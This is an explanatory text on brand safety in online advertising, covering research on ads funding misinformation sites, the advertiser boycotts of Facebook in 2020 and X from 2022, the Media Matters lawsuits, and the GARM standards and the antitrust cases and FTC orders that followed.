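People may also object to a company's ads on a site they have never visited. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (*Nature*, 2024), Ahmad, Sen and colleagues examined where companies' ads ran, how customers reacted when they found out, and what managers knew.

The placement data cover 5,485 websites from 2019 to 2021, of which 1,276 published misinformation. The researchers identified the misinformation sites using lists from the rating company NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index and earlier studies. Their ad records came from a commercial service that crawled sites daily. They found ads on 74.5% of the misinformation sites. In each of 23 industries, between 46% and 82% of advertisers had ads on such a site at least once.

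Among the 100 most active advertisers of each year, an average of 79.8% of the companies that used automated advertising platforms in a given week had ads on a misinformation site that week, compared with 7.74% of those that did not. The researchers still found a large gap after accounting for industry and trends over time.

This is a correlation, and companies that use platforms may run more ads on more sites. But automated buying is designed to place ads on many sites without the advertiser choosing them, so some of that extra reach is how the platforms cause the problem. The comparison also treats a company with one stray ad the same as one with thousands, so it does not show that platform users spent ten times as much on misinformation.

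To measure customers' reactions, the researchers recruited 4,039 American internet users and offered one in five of them a $25 gift card. Participants ranked six companies that sold fast food, food delivery or rides, and chose the card they wanted. After reading some information, they could change their choice. In the control group, which read about news and misinformation but not about advertisers, 4% switched.

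Among people who learned that their favourite company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites, the rate was 13 percentage points higher. The increase was still 10 points when people were also told that automated platforms played a large part in this. It was 8 points in another group, who saw a ranking in which all six companies had advertised on such sites.

People who switched after reading about the ads gave up about $9.85 of the card's $25 value on average, based on their earlier ratings of the options. Because they gave up something of value, their choices are stronger evidence than a survey in which people promise to boycott a brand. Women and people who had voted for Joe Biden were more likely to switch, and frequent customers of the company were less likely.

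The estimate is still for customers who learn about a company's ads just before choosing among close substitutes. Most customers never hear about a placement. If 1% of customers did and the effect were the same, the company would lose about 0.13% of its customers. The researchers also measured only one choice, so they could not tell how long the reaction would last.

### Managers who did not know

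Ahmad and colleagues studied why companies did not keep their ads off such sites, despite the risk that customers would react this way. They surveyed 442 people, mostly executives and managers, who had taken executive courses at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon.

Only 20% of the managers thought their own company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Among those who asked the researchers to check and whose companies were in the data, about 81% worked for companies whose ads had appeared there. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the two groups are not the same and companies in the data are probably heavier advertisers than the rest. Still, 62% of those who learned that their ads had appeared on these sites said they were surprised. The managers overestimated other companies' presence on the sites, though.

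They underestimated the role of automated buying. On average they guessed that ads from 44.5% of companies using the platforms appeared on misinformation sites, compared with 79.8% in the data. Only 41% believed that consumers react against such companies.

Of the managers, 74% gave their company's name and an email address to have its ads checked, and 18% signed up for a 15-minute session on avoiding misinformation sites. The researchers also told a random part of the sample how much more often companies using ad platforms appeared on such sites. Overall, this did not make managers more likely to ask which platforms had the best record, but it raised requests for this information by 36 percentage points among 68 managers who doubted that their ads had appeared there but were unsure. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the group is small, so the result is tentative and needs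 further research.

### Matching the control to the harm

An advertiser worried only about how ordinary viewers will react can accept a few mistakes. The filter in the earlier example let through 100 unsafe impressions out of 2,000,000. Even if everyone who saw one of those ads stopped buying, the lost sales would be negligible for a national brand. Such an advertiser has a reason to avoid openly hateful content but little reason to block serious news.

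An advertiser also should not pay much more for a guarantee that its placements will be safe. Advertising professionals told Johnson and colleagues that they would pay about 50% more for one. At that premium, a £10,000 campaign would avoid 2,000 bad impressions but buy only 1.33 million impressions instead of 2 million. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* shows that vendors' ratings often conflict, so they could not honestly offer the guarantee anyway.

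A publicised screenshot is a different problem, because one of those 100 impressions could be enough. Lists of sites and channels that a person has approved are a better defence against this than a filter that is usually right. Responding quickly also helps. In an experiment with 559 people, Grewal and colleagues found an average brand rating of 4.77 when the company apologised immediately, 4.33 when it waited weeks and 4.04 when it did not respond.

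Some boycotts may partly be a public response of this kind. During the 2019 scandal over comments on children's videos, an agency executive told AdExchanger that brands would briefly leave YouTube to send a message after being named and shamed. Leaving can make sense for that purpose regardless of what it costs the platform, even if no viewer thought less of the brand.

The objection to funding the content holds regardless of how viewers react or whether newspapers report the placement. A racist site gets the money even if its visitors like a brand better for advertising there. Bellman's null result therefore doesn't justify a company continuing to pay for ads on Isis videos. Some controls protect the brand's name without stopping the payment. For example, if a vendor's tag hides an ad after the advertiser has bought the impression, nobody can photograph the ad, but the site may still be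 paid.

An advertiser can stop the money only if it knows which sites and sellers received it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that platforms help advertisers see whether their ads run on misinformation sites. They also suggest telling consumers, with a label on the ad or a ranking of companies at the point of purchase. The platforms are well placed to do this, but the researchers doubt that platforms have an incentive to, since they earn revenue from the same ads.

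## The boycotts of Facebook and X

An advertiser that can't control where a platform puts its ads can still stop advertising there. In the bidding formula, this means setting the budget B for that platform to zero, which gives up the good impressions along with the bad. One company's departure seldom has much effect on a large platform, so campaigners try to get many companies to leave together.

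Advertisers left Facebook in July 2020 and began leaving Twitter (now X) in late 2022. Facebook lost very little money but made several concessions. X lost more than half of its ad revenue and loosened its rules on hateful content.

### Stop Hate for Profit

On 17 June 2020, a coalition of American campaign groups, including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and Sleeping Giants, asked companies not to advertise on Facebook in July. A police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd three weeks earlier. Facebook had left up a post about the resulting protests in which President Trump wrote "when the looting starts, the shooting starts".

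The coalition called its campaign Stop Hate for Profit and published nine demands. Hill (2025, *Stop hate for profit*) drew on more than 100 documents and eight interviews, and describes the demands' themes as accountability, decency and support for victims of hate and harassment. Most of the demands were about Facebook's rules and how it enforced them, so a company could support the campaign even if its own ads had never appeared beside a hateful post.

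About 1,100 advertisers joined, among them Verizon, Patagonia and Ben & Jerry's, but it was not always clear who was boycotting Facebook. Coca-Cola paused its ads on all social media to "reassess our internal policies", according to Digital Trends. Procter & Gamble and Walmart cut their Facebook spending sharply without joining. Some participants kept using other advertising tools linked to Facebook, and one activist told Hill that they "hadn't really stopped advertising through Facebook".

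Companies also had reasons to join the boycott that had little to do with changing the platform. Hill's interviewees described pressure from employees, particularly at firms that had been slow to respond to the protests. The pandemic had already reduced marketing budgets, so some firms could present lower ad spending as support for the boycott.

### Nine million advertisers

The best spending figures come from the analytics company Pathmatics, which estimated that Facebook's 100 biggest advertisers spent $221.4 million between 1 and 29 July, 12% less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. Nine of the 100 had formally announced a cut, and their spending fell from $26.2 million to about $500,000. Hsu and Lutz (2020) reported these figures in *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*, a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

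Facebook's revenue in the previous quarter was $18.7 billion, or about $6.2 billion a month, so the nine companies' $25.7 million cut was about 0.4% of a month's revenue. But Pathmatics evidently tracks only part of the spending. Facebook said that its top 100 advertisers supplied 16% of its revenue, which comes to about $1 billion a month, four times Pathmatics' estimate. Even if the nine companies' cut was also four times as large, it was less than 2% of a month's revenue.

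The same gap may explain why Search Engine Land's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?*, which also used Pathmatics' data, put the top 100's share of revenue at only 6%. Hill cites a much higher estimate of the boycotters' worth to Facebook, about $7 billion for 200 major corporations. That estimate seems doubtful, because the entire top 100, at 16% of revenue, were worth about $12 billion a year, and only nine of them had formally announced a cut.

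The other 84% of Facebook's revenue came from more than 9 million advertisers, who paid an average of about $1,700 each that quarter. At that average, about 1.7 million advertisers together would spend as much as the top 100. The number of companies in a boycott is therefore a poor measure of its financial effect.

Small advertisers also helped replace the money that large ones withdrew. As on YouTube in 2017, when a boycotter gave up an impression, the next bidder could take it. A local gym, for example, would get a small discount, which gave it a reason to buy more.

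Small businesses are also hard to recruit to a boycott, because many depend on Facebook to reach customers and none is large enough for its absence to matter to Facebook. At DEG, a Kansas agency with small and midsize clients, 60% of clients joined the boycott for July. Four in five of those planned to return in August, and the agency's head of media said many had decided that staying away was "too much for them during a difficult economic time".

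ListenFirst's *Learning From #StopHateForProfit July And If The Boycott Is Carrying Into August* (2020) found that the brands in its data launched 67% fewer new ads on Facebook and Instagram in July than a year earlier. This counts new ads, not spending, and the pandemic probably accounts for some of the fall. Facebook's total ad revenue in the first three weeks of July was 10% higher than a year before, and its revenue for the third quarter was more than $21 billion.

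Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, since Facebook was recovering from the first months of the pandemic. But with its sales rising by billions of dollars, Facebook was under no financial pressure to give in.

### What Facebook conceded

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company would not change its policies because of "a threat to a small percent of our revenue", and predicted that the advertisers would be "back soon enough". He was largely right about their return. However, Facebook did change some of its policies that summer and autumn:

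- On 26 June, Zuckerberg announced warning labels for posts like Trump's and tighter rules on ads and on false claims about voting.
- On 30 June, Facebook removed groups and accounts linked to the Boogaloo movement, an anti-government extremist movement.
- In July, it published an unflattering audit of its record on civil rights and agreed to hire a senior civil rights executive.
- In October, it banned Holocaust denial.

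The campaign counted several of these as victories, and it had demanded some of them. But Facebook must have started the audit before anyone proposed a boycott, and it was also under pressure from Congress and its critics before a presidential election. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Digital Trends that the boycott appeared to have had little effect. Hill concluded that the boycott added to criticism already pushing Facebook towards change, which seems about right.

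The timing suggests that bad publicity mattered more than lost ad sales. Zuckerberg announced the first changes five days before July began, when the boycott had cost Facebook almost nothing. Its shares fell 8.3% that day as Unilever said it would stop advertising there for the rest of the year.

Facebook also pointed worried advertisers to its membership in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an industry body in which large advertisers and platforms agreed on standards. Hill argues that Facebook used this membership to protect itself. It could show that it was working with advertisers on safety without accepting the campaign's demands about racism, a subject that GARM's own documents did not take up as a cause.

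Most of the boycotters had agreed to stop advertising for only a month, so they had little influence over what Facebook did later. Hill notes that Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, has since made its definition of hateful conduct more permissive.

### The departures from X

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and made deep cuts to its moderation teams. Advertisers began to leave, at different times and without a shared list of demands. Several large companies later told a court that they had each chosen rival platforms because Musk had fired the employees who kept the site "welcoming to users", according to Scarcella's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*.

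A second wave of advertisers left X a year later. On 15 November 2023, Musk replied "You have said the actual truth" to a post that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. The next day Media Matters for America, a left-leaning watchdog, published an article with screenshots of well-known companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Saleem's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters* lists Apple, Disney, Comcast and IBM among the companies that then halted their ads. Because the two events were a day apart, nobody can say how many left because of the screenshots and how many because of Musk's reply. Later that month, Musk publicly swore at the advertisers who had left.

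X sued Media Matters on 20 November. According to TheBlaze, X accused the group of "maliciously" suggesting to advertisers that their posts had appeared beside neo-Nazi content, to drive them away. In its complaint, X did not deny that the screenshots were real, but alleged that Media Matters had built its test to produce them by using an account old enough to escape X's ad filter for new users, following only extremist accounts and large advertisers, and refreshing the feed until the pairings appeared. X said that no other user had seen the ads for IBM, Comcast or Oracle beside that content.

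If X is right, the test greatly exaggerated how often an ordinary user would see such a pairing. Following only extremists makes any given ad more likely to appear beside an extremist post, and refreshing the feed loads more ads. Suppose one ad in 1,000 in such a feed appears beside an openly Nazi post. Someone who sees 50 ads a day would see the first pairing after about 20 days, on average. A tester who loads 1,000 ads in an afternoon has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

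The Media Matters test was still a fair way to check whether X's controls reliably kept ads away from Nazi posts, and they did not. Some real users also follow mostly extremist accounts. X could count how many ads it showed those users, but Media Matters could not. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the article implied. The screenshots proved that X could not guarantee safe placements, but they would have misled a reader who took them as typical of X.

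### Lawsuits and investigations

The Texas lawsuit has moved slowly. In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss it, letting the claims go forward without deciding whether they were true (Hetzner, 2024, *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock*). O'Connor had bought and sold shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, during the year X sued, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*.

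The two sides then spent much of 2025 arguing over whether to move the case to California, as Media Matters wanted. O'Connor refused in May, and an appeals court told him in July to reconsider. He refused again in September (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). X has also sued in Ireland and Singapore. A different appeals court allowed those suits to continue because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*).

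In April 2026, the Texas court ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). X had sued more than two years earlier, and no jury had yet considered whether the article was misleading. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on these disputes. Adalytics is in a similar position because DoubleVerify is suing it.

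The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri also investigated Media Matters and demanded documents, but federal courts in Washington blocked both inquiries as probable retaliation for protected speech, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sent the group a demand of its own. It sought the group's budgets, every study the group had done or commissioned on advertising on digital platforms, and the data and code needed to repeat those studies (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The FTC argued that it was investigating possible collusion among advertisers. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August, finding that "retaliatory animus" had probably motivated it (Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025)). In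 October, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to lift her order.

The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026, along with similar ones to the rating company NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. It had just settled what it called related claims against major advertisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). Media Matters (2026) says instead that the FTC dropped the demand because it expected to lose its appeal after a hostile hearing. A binding agreement bars the FTC from ever sending Media Matters a similar demand, and the FTC has stated in writing that the group is not the target of any investigation. The case therefore ended without a final court finding of retaliation.

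### What X lost

Outsiders could only estimate X's revenue until 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now X's owner, published its accounts so it could sell shares to the public. Their estimates were often too high. For example, the research company eMarketer had forecast $2.26 billion of ad revenue for 2025, but the actual figure was $1.8 billion (Digital Applied, 2026).

SpaceX also disclosed that X's ad revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, which it blamed on a "loss of advertising partners", according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. It then rose by $116 million in 2025, a figure quoted in *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was a Fantasy*. Working backwards from 2025 gives approximate totals for the two earlier years:

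| Period | Ad revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021, the last full year before the sale | $4.5 billion |
| 2023 | about $2.3 billion |
| 2024 | about $1.7 billion |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $0.87 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $0.71 billion |

Almost four-fifths of the fall in X's revenue between 2021 and 2024 had happened by the end of 2023, only six weeks after the Media Matters article, so the article can't have caused most of the decline. At most, it contributed to the $595 million drop in 2024, along with Musk's own remarks. Some of the earlier decline may have had nothing to do with content, since X could also have lost revenue by losing users.

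The increase in 2025 suggested that some advertisers were coming back. SpaceX said that existing partners were spending more, but its accounts do not name them. Some companies might have returned because they feared a lawsuit. The recovery has not lasted. Kirkland (2026) reports in *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* that ad revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $367 million, down $83 million from a year earlier and about a third of the $1.08 billion that Twitter earned in the same quarter of 2022.

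SpaceX attributes this year's fall to X's move to new advertising software. Monitor's *X le še bleda senca Twitterja* (2026) questions this explanation because SpaceX's finance chief credited the same software with the small rise from $343 million in the first quarter. Both explanations could be true if the move disrupted sales at first and helped later, but it will take a few more quarters to tell.

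### When a boycott changes a platform

The financial damage from a boycott depends on who leaves, for how long, and how much of their money other advertisers replace. As a share of the platform's yearly revenue, the loss is roughly

$$L = s\,(1 - r)\,\frac{t}{12}$$

where s is the share of revenue that came from the companies that left, r is the fraction of their spending that others replace, and t is the number of months they stay away. If all of Facebook's top 100 had left for July and other bidders had replaced half of their spending, Facebook would have lost 0.16 × 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.7% of a year's revenue. Staying away for a whole year would have raised the loss to 8%.

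X's revenue in 2024 was more than 60% below Twitter's in 2021. If departing advertisers caused most of the drop, they must have supplied a large part of Twitter's revenue, and smaller advertisers can't have replaced much of it. According to Social Media Today, SpaceX told investors that it expects to "diversify our advertiser base over time".

| | Facebook, 2020 | X, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on large brands | Low: the top 100 supplied 16% of revenue | Probably high |
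| Demands | Nine, published in advance | No common list |
| Length | One month for most | Years for some |
| Complaint | Mostly the platform's rules | Both rules and placements |
| Revenue | Kept growing | Fell by more than 60% by 2024 |
| Response | Several concessions, some of them since loosened | Lawsuits and looser rules |

By the formula, X's advertisers had far more power than Facebook's, yet they got much less. One reason is that nobody had told X exactly what would bring all the advertisers back. Another is that Musk controls the company and was willing to lose their money. Facebook's managers had to think about a falling share price, and hiring a civil rights executive was a cheap way to answer critics.

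YouTube's record fits this pattern. In February 2019, it turned off comments on tens of millions of videos within two weeks of a few large advertisers leaving. The complaint was narrow, YouTube could fix it by itself, and the fix cost little revenue. Advertisers could also check whether the comments were gone, whereas people can disagree indefinitely about whether Facebook has met a demand to stop amplifying hate.

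The boycotts of the three platforms suggest that a boycott works best when it pushes a platform to make a specific, affordable change it has been putting off, and that it is a poor way to overrule an owner who disagrees with the advertisers. Three platforms are too few to establish a rule, however, and each boycott took place in different political circumstances. X's remaining advertisers now have even less leverage, because their $367 million was only about 5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

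### Freedom to leave and pressure on speech

The argument over advertiser boycotts is about companies that leave a platform together, and about campaigns that ask them to leave until it removes lawful posts. Few people dispute that one company may stop buying ads on a site it dislikes. No platform has a right to a company's money, and an advertiser forced to keep paying would be funding speech against its will.

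Critics on the right regard this as private censorship. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles campaign groups, describes Stop Hate for Profit's demands as "demands for censorship". X made a similar complaint in an antitrust suit against advertisers. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and X is trying to revive it.

Hill identifies a second group of critics, who worry about women, sexual minorities, journalists and activists. Advertisers tend to avoid anything that looks risky, so platforms that want their money may restrict harmless content. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content to attract advertisers, it destroyed forums that transgender people and sex workers had relied on. Hill does not treat the two groups' complaints as equivalent, but both groups are concerned that unelected companies are influencing what other people may say.

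Defenders of the boycotts can point out that platforms already shape speech for commercial reasons and that advertisers who stay also influence them. But this doesn't answer the complaint of a Tumblr user who lost a community despite breaking no law.

The objection is weaker when advertisers complain only about placements. If X keeps an airline's ads away from Nazi posts, people can still publish and read those posts. The writers may earn less, but they had no claim on the airline's money. Most of Stop Hate for Profit's demands went further, because removing a group from Facebook also affects members who have never seen an ad from any of the 1,100 companies.

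## Common brand safety standards and the US antitrust cases

X's antitrust suit is about the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), the industry body whose standards Facebook pointed to in 2020 when advertisers were leaving. GARM began as an attempt to agree on definitions. Until 2018, agencies, advertisers and platforms each had their own terms for the content that ads should avoid, so a platform that promised to keep ads off "extremist" videos might define the word differently from its customers.

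### The floor and the three tiers

Ad agencies wrote the first common definitions of brand safety. In April 2018 the 4A's, the trade association for American ad agencies, launched the Advertiser Protection Bureau (APB). Mondaq's *4A's and Agencies Issue APB on Unsafe Ad Environments* lists eight members, including GroupM (part of WPP), Publicis and Omnicom. They pledged to notify one another when any agency's ads appeared in an "unsafe environment". According to WARC, 4A's head Marla Kaplowitz acknowledged that advertisers tolerate very different levels of risk, but she wanted a minimum they could all accept.

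That September the 4A's (2018) released two documents. The brand safety floor lists content unfit for any advertising. The brand suitability framework grades other sensitive content as high, medium or low risk, and each advertiser decides how much risk to take.

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which represents large advertisers, set up GARM in June 2019 and brought the sellers of ad space into the discussion. By June 2022 GARM had 122 members: 61 advertisers, six agency groups, 11 media platforms, nine advertising technology companies and 35 industry associations, according to GARM's *3 Years of Progress* (2022).

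In September 2020 GARM published its own version of the floor and framework, based on the APB's. It had 11 categories: sexual content, weapons, crime, death and military conflict, piracy, hate speech, obscenity, drugs and alcohol, spam, terrorism, and "debated sensitive social issues". GARM added misinformation in June 2022. These are three of the categories, abridged from GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework*:

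| Category | No ads at all | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Promotion of graphic terrorist activity | Disturbing or insensitive depictions | Drama, breaking news, opinion pieces | News features, educational material |
| Debated social issues | Harmful treatment that demeans a group or incites conflict | Negative or partisan discussion | Drama, breaking news or opinion on partisan advocacy | News features, educational material |
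| Misinformation | False or wilfully misleading content directly linked to harm | Glamorised misinformation | Drama, breaking news or opinion about it | News features, educational material |

*Beautiful Nasheed*, the jihadist song that carried the Mercedes ad, would fall below this floor. A newspaper's report about the song would be medium risk as breaking news and low risk as a feature. The framework classifies breaking news and opinion pieces as medium risk in every category except sexual content, so an advertiser that accepts only low-risk content also avoids most same-day reporting on wars and crimes.

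The drafting was uneven. The high-risk entry for spam and malware describes online piracy, apparently because somebody copied it from the row for piracy.

Misinformation was the hardest category to define. The agencies discussed it in July 2020 but put it off as "complicated and important". The definition that GARM adopted two years later requires a direct connection to harm, so it would cover a false cancer cure but not a false story about a film star's haircut. The definition's phrase "wilfully misleading" is harder to apply. A reviewer can recognise pornography on sight, but has to judge the writer's intent before calling a selective news story wilfully misleading.

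### What a shared definition is good for

If each of GARM's 61 advertisers wrote its own definitions and each of the 11 platforms had to interpret them, there would be 671 pairs of definitions to reconcile. With one shared set of categories, each advertiser and platform would translate its own rules once, for a total of 72 translations.

Buyers can also use common categories to compare sellers. Many platforms offer settings with names like "standard" or "limited" inventory, but two settings with the same name may exclude different content. WFA's *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* (2023) introduced a voluntary template for platforms and vendors to disclose what each setting included. GARM also agreed on eight measures of how well platforms kept ads away from harmful content. As a result, YouTube began reporting an "Advertising Safety Error Rate".

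Common categories let vendors use one rating for many customers. But software can still apply the same definition inconsistently, and in the audit described earlier, vendors often disagreed about hate speech.

### The House inquiry and X's lawsuit

In March 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, began demanding documents to investigate GARM and related organisations. The committee obtained more than 185,000 pages and one transcribed interview, according to *The Delusion of Collusion* (2024), a report by the committee's Democrats. On 10 July 2024 the Republican staff published an interim report accusing GARM of colluding to cut off money to content it disliked. They concluded that its conduct was "likely illegal under the antitrust laws".

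X sued the WFA on 6 August. The suit eventually named ten companies as well: Mars, Nestlé, Tyson, CVS, Abbott, Colgate-Palmolive, Lego, Shell, Ørsted and Pinterest. X alleged that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, and that dozens more had substantially cut their spending.

The WFA shut GARM on 8 August, according to the notice it added to its *GARM Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* (2022). No court had yet considered the accusations. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* argues that the suit could achieve its purpose without succeeding, because the cost of defending it and the pressure from Congress were enough to close GARM.

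X and the advertisers disputed whether there was an agreement to leave the platform. X argued that GARM's rules required members to agree in advance to joint action, as quoted in MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025). The advertisers said they had decided independently. One of X's exhibits supports the advertisers. In it, GARM's head, Rob Rakowitz, told an advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member".

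### Judge Boyle's ruling

On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit without settling that question. She ruled that even if the advertisers had boycotted X together, X had not suffered an antitrust injury.

A private company that sues under US antitrust law must show antitrust injury, meaning a loss caused by a reduction in competition. A bakery has an antitrust injury if it pays more for flour because two mills secretly fixed their prices, but not if it loses money because its customers moved to a better bakery.

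Boyle considered two ways a boycott of X might have reduced competition, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. It might have helped a rival platform corner the market, but X had not alleged that the advertisers left for this purpose. X said Pinterest had benefited, but not that the advertisers had moved there as part of a deal to avoid X. Alternatively, the boycotters might have tried to stop X from selling space to other advertisers, but X had not alleged that either.

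She also rejected the idea that GARM stood between X and its customers, because GARM did not buy advertising space from X and resell it. GARM was an advertisers' organisation, so a boycott through it amounted to the customers themselves deciding not to buy. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson, quotes her conclusion that X's only alleged harm was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X".

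Boyle dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, so X cannot amend and refile them. The claims against Ørsted and some brands' foreign companies failed because her court had no jurisdiction, so X could in theory bring them elsewhere. She also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble without deciding its merits, saying it had "nothing to do with Texas" (JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*).

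### X's appeal

X's case depends on the claim that advertisers acted "collectively". Competition depends on each customer being free to leave a seller, but if a large group of customers agree to leave together, the seller can no longer win them back one at a time. For example, if 50 supermarkets agree not to buy from a farm until it changes how it treats its workers, they have stopped competing with one another for its produce, even though each could refuse alone and the cause may be good.

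Yun (2026) argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, they harm that partner directly, whether or not one of its competitors is involved.

The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, supports neither side but also thinks Boyle was wrong. Its *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* argues that she merged two questions. To test for antitrust injury, a court should assume that the boycott unlawfully reduced competition and ask whether X's losses came from that reduction. On this assumption, the losses did come from it, because X alleges that powerful buyers jointly stopped it from competing for their business. The institute takes no position on the separate question of whether the boycott really reduced competition.

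X could therefore win the appeal on antitrust injury and still lose the case. It would need to allege plausible harm to competition, and eventually prove that the advertisers had an agreement. Boyle seems unlikely to accept that X has plausibly alleged such harm. Scarcella quotes her finding that "the very nature of the alleged conspiracy does not state an antitrust claim".

On 29 July 2026 X and the WFA settled. The WFA had won in the lower court, but it said in a joint statement that it would not revive GARM or create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X continued its appeal against the ten companies. The Justice Department backed X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

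The brands told the appeals court that Boyle was right and that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

### The Commission's case against the agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a separate theory, with different defendants and different victims. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued WPP's media-buying company, Publicis and Dentsu, three of the agency groups that buy ads for large companies. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the agencies should have competed for clients by offering different approaches to brand safety, but agreed not to.

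Under this theory, the direct victims are the agencies' clients. An advertiser unhappy with one agency's standard would find the same standard at the others, and would lose any better or cheaper approach that competition might have produced. Boyle's reasoning does not defeat this claim, because only private plaintiffs have to show antitrust injury.

The agencies had market power, the Commission argues, because the six biggest groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that advertisers spent through US media buyers in 2023, or 52%. It relies heavily on their own documents:

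- In 2017 Omnicom was using a scorecard that plotted each client's "risk vs cost", which suggests that agencies once tailored their approach.
- In late 2019 a Publicis executive wanted to keep its brand safety guide for staff and clients, rather than publish it as WPP had done.
- In July 2019 another Publicis draft proposed that agencies alert one another to content to "avoid and blacklist".
- In early 2022 IPG told rival agencies that it was using NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, to avoid sources that failed its test. Publicis told them what it would advise its own clients.

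The last two are more damaging than the shared definitions, because agencies can use the same vocabulary without telling competitors which publishers they plan to avoid. But a draft does not prove that anyone carried out the proposal, and the APB had publicly announced its alert system in 2018.

Rakowitz also emailed the agencies in 2021 to remind them that the first rule of Fight Club is not to talk about Fight Club. He may have been joking, but the email could be read as a request for secrecy, and the organisation later had to show that it had nothing to hide.

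The agencies' defenders have a good argument about the purpose of the standards, because the framework named no publishers, members could ignore it, and it gave buyers and sellers a common language. The House Democrats call the framework "procompetitive" and argue that a court would have to weigh these benefits against any harm. Twitter also saw benefits before Musk bought it, and said it was "proud to be working with the GARM community". According to the 4A's (2020), the APB found in 2020 that trusted news publishers were brand-safe, so it was not simply trying to move money away from news, though the finding did not settle which publishers deserved trust.

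The floor was less clearly voluntary for an agency's clients. In a June 2020 report, WPP wrote that the floor "must continue to be observed, avoided and acted on", while encouraging advertisers to choose their own level of risk above it. An agency could easily have applied the floor to the campaigns of a client that never asked about it.

The Commission's evidence is weakest on the effects. It says conservative publishers suffered "dramatic declines" in ad sales around the time GARM added misinformation, but gives no figures. Breitbart, its most prominent example, had already lost most of its big-brand advertising by early 2017, more than a year before the APB existed.

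Breitbart still matters to the argument about neutrality. The Commission alleges that in November 2021 Rakowitz suggested adding "wilfully misleading" to the definition of misinformation, and gave Breitbart's selective use of facts as the example. Definitions need to be tested on examples, but a publisher could reasonably object if competing ad buyers helped choose the wording with its site in mind.

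No judge or jury has weighed these documents, because the agencies settled on the day the Commission sued. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu admitted no liability.

### What the orders forbid

The FTC obtained its first order when Omnicom bought IPG for $13.5 billion, creating the world's largest media-buying agency. The order, which became final in September 2025, bars Omnicom from steering ads away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, except at a client's "express and individualized direction". Orders against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu followed in April 2026. Havas agreed to a similar order later that year, and the FTC reports that the court has approved it. All of the "Big Six" agency groups, now five since the merger, are therefore under an order.

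The law firm Proskauer describes the three April orders as materially identical. The one for WPP, FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), has these main terms:

- WPP may not agree with another agency to restrict business with any publisher over its news or its political or social commentary.
- It may not direct clients' ads using lists or ratings that sort publishers by political or ideological viewpoint, by a third party's journalistic standards, or by commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion.
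- It may use such a list if a client expressly directs it to, but may not offer that client's list to another client.
- It must appoint a monitor for five years and file annual compliance reports. The order lasts ten years and covers only the United States.

WPP employs and pays the monitor, but Commission staff must approve the appointment and generally must consent before WPP can dismiss the monitor. Outsiders, including excluded publishers, can complain to the monitor.

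In its announcement, the FTC said the orders would prevent agreements on common brand safety standards. The text of the orders bars only agreements about news and political or social commentary, so agencies could apparently still agree on what counts as pornography or piracy. They may decide that even these agreements are not worth the legal risk.

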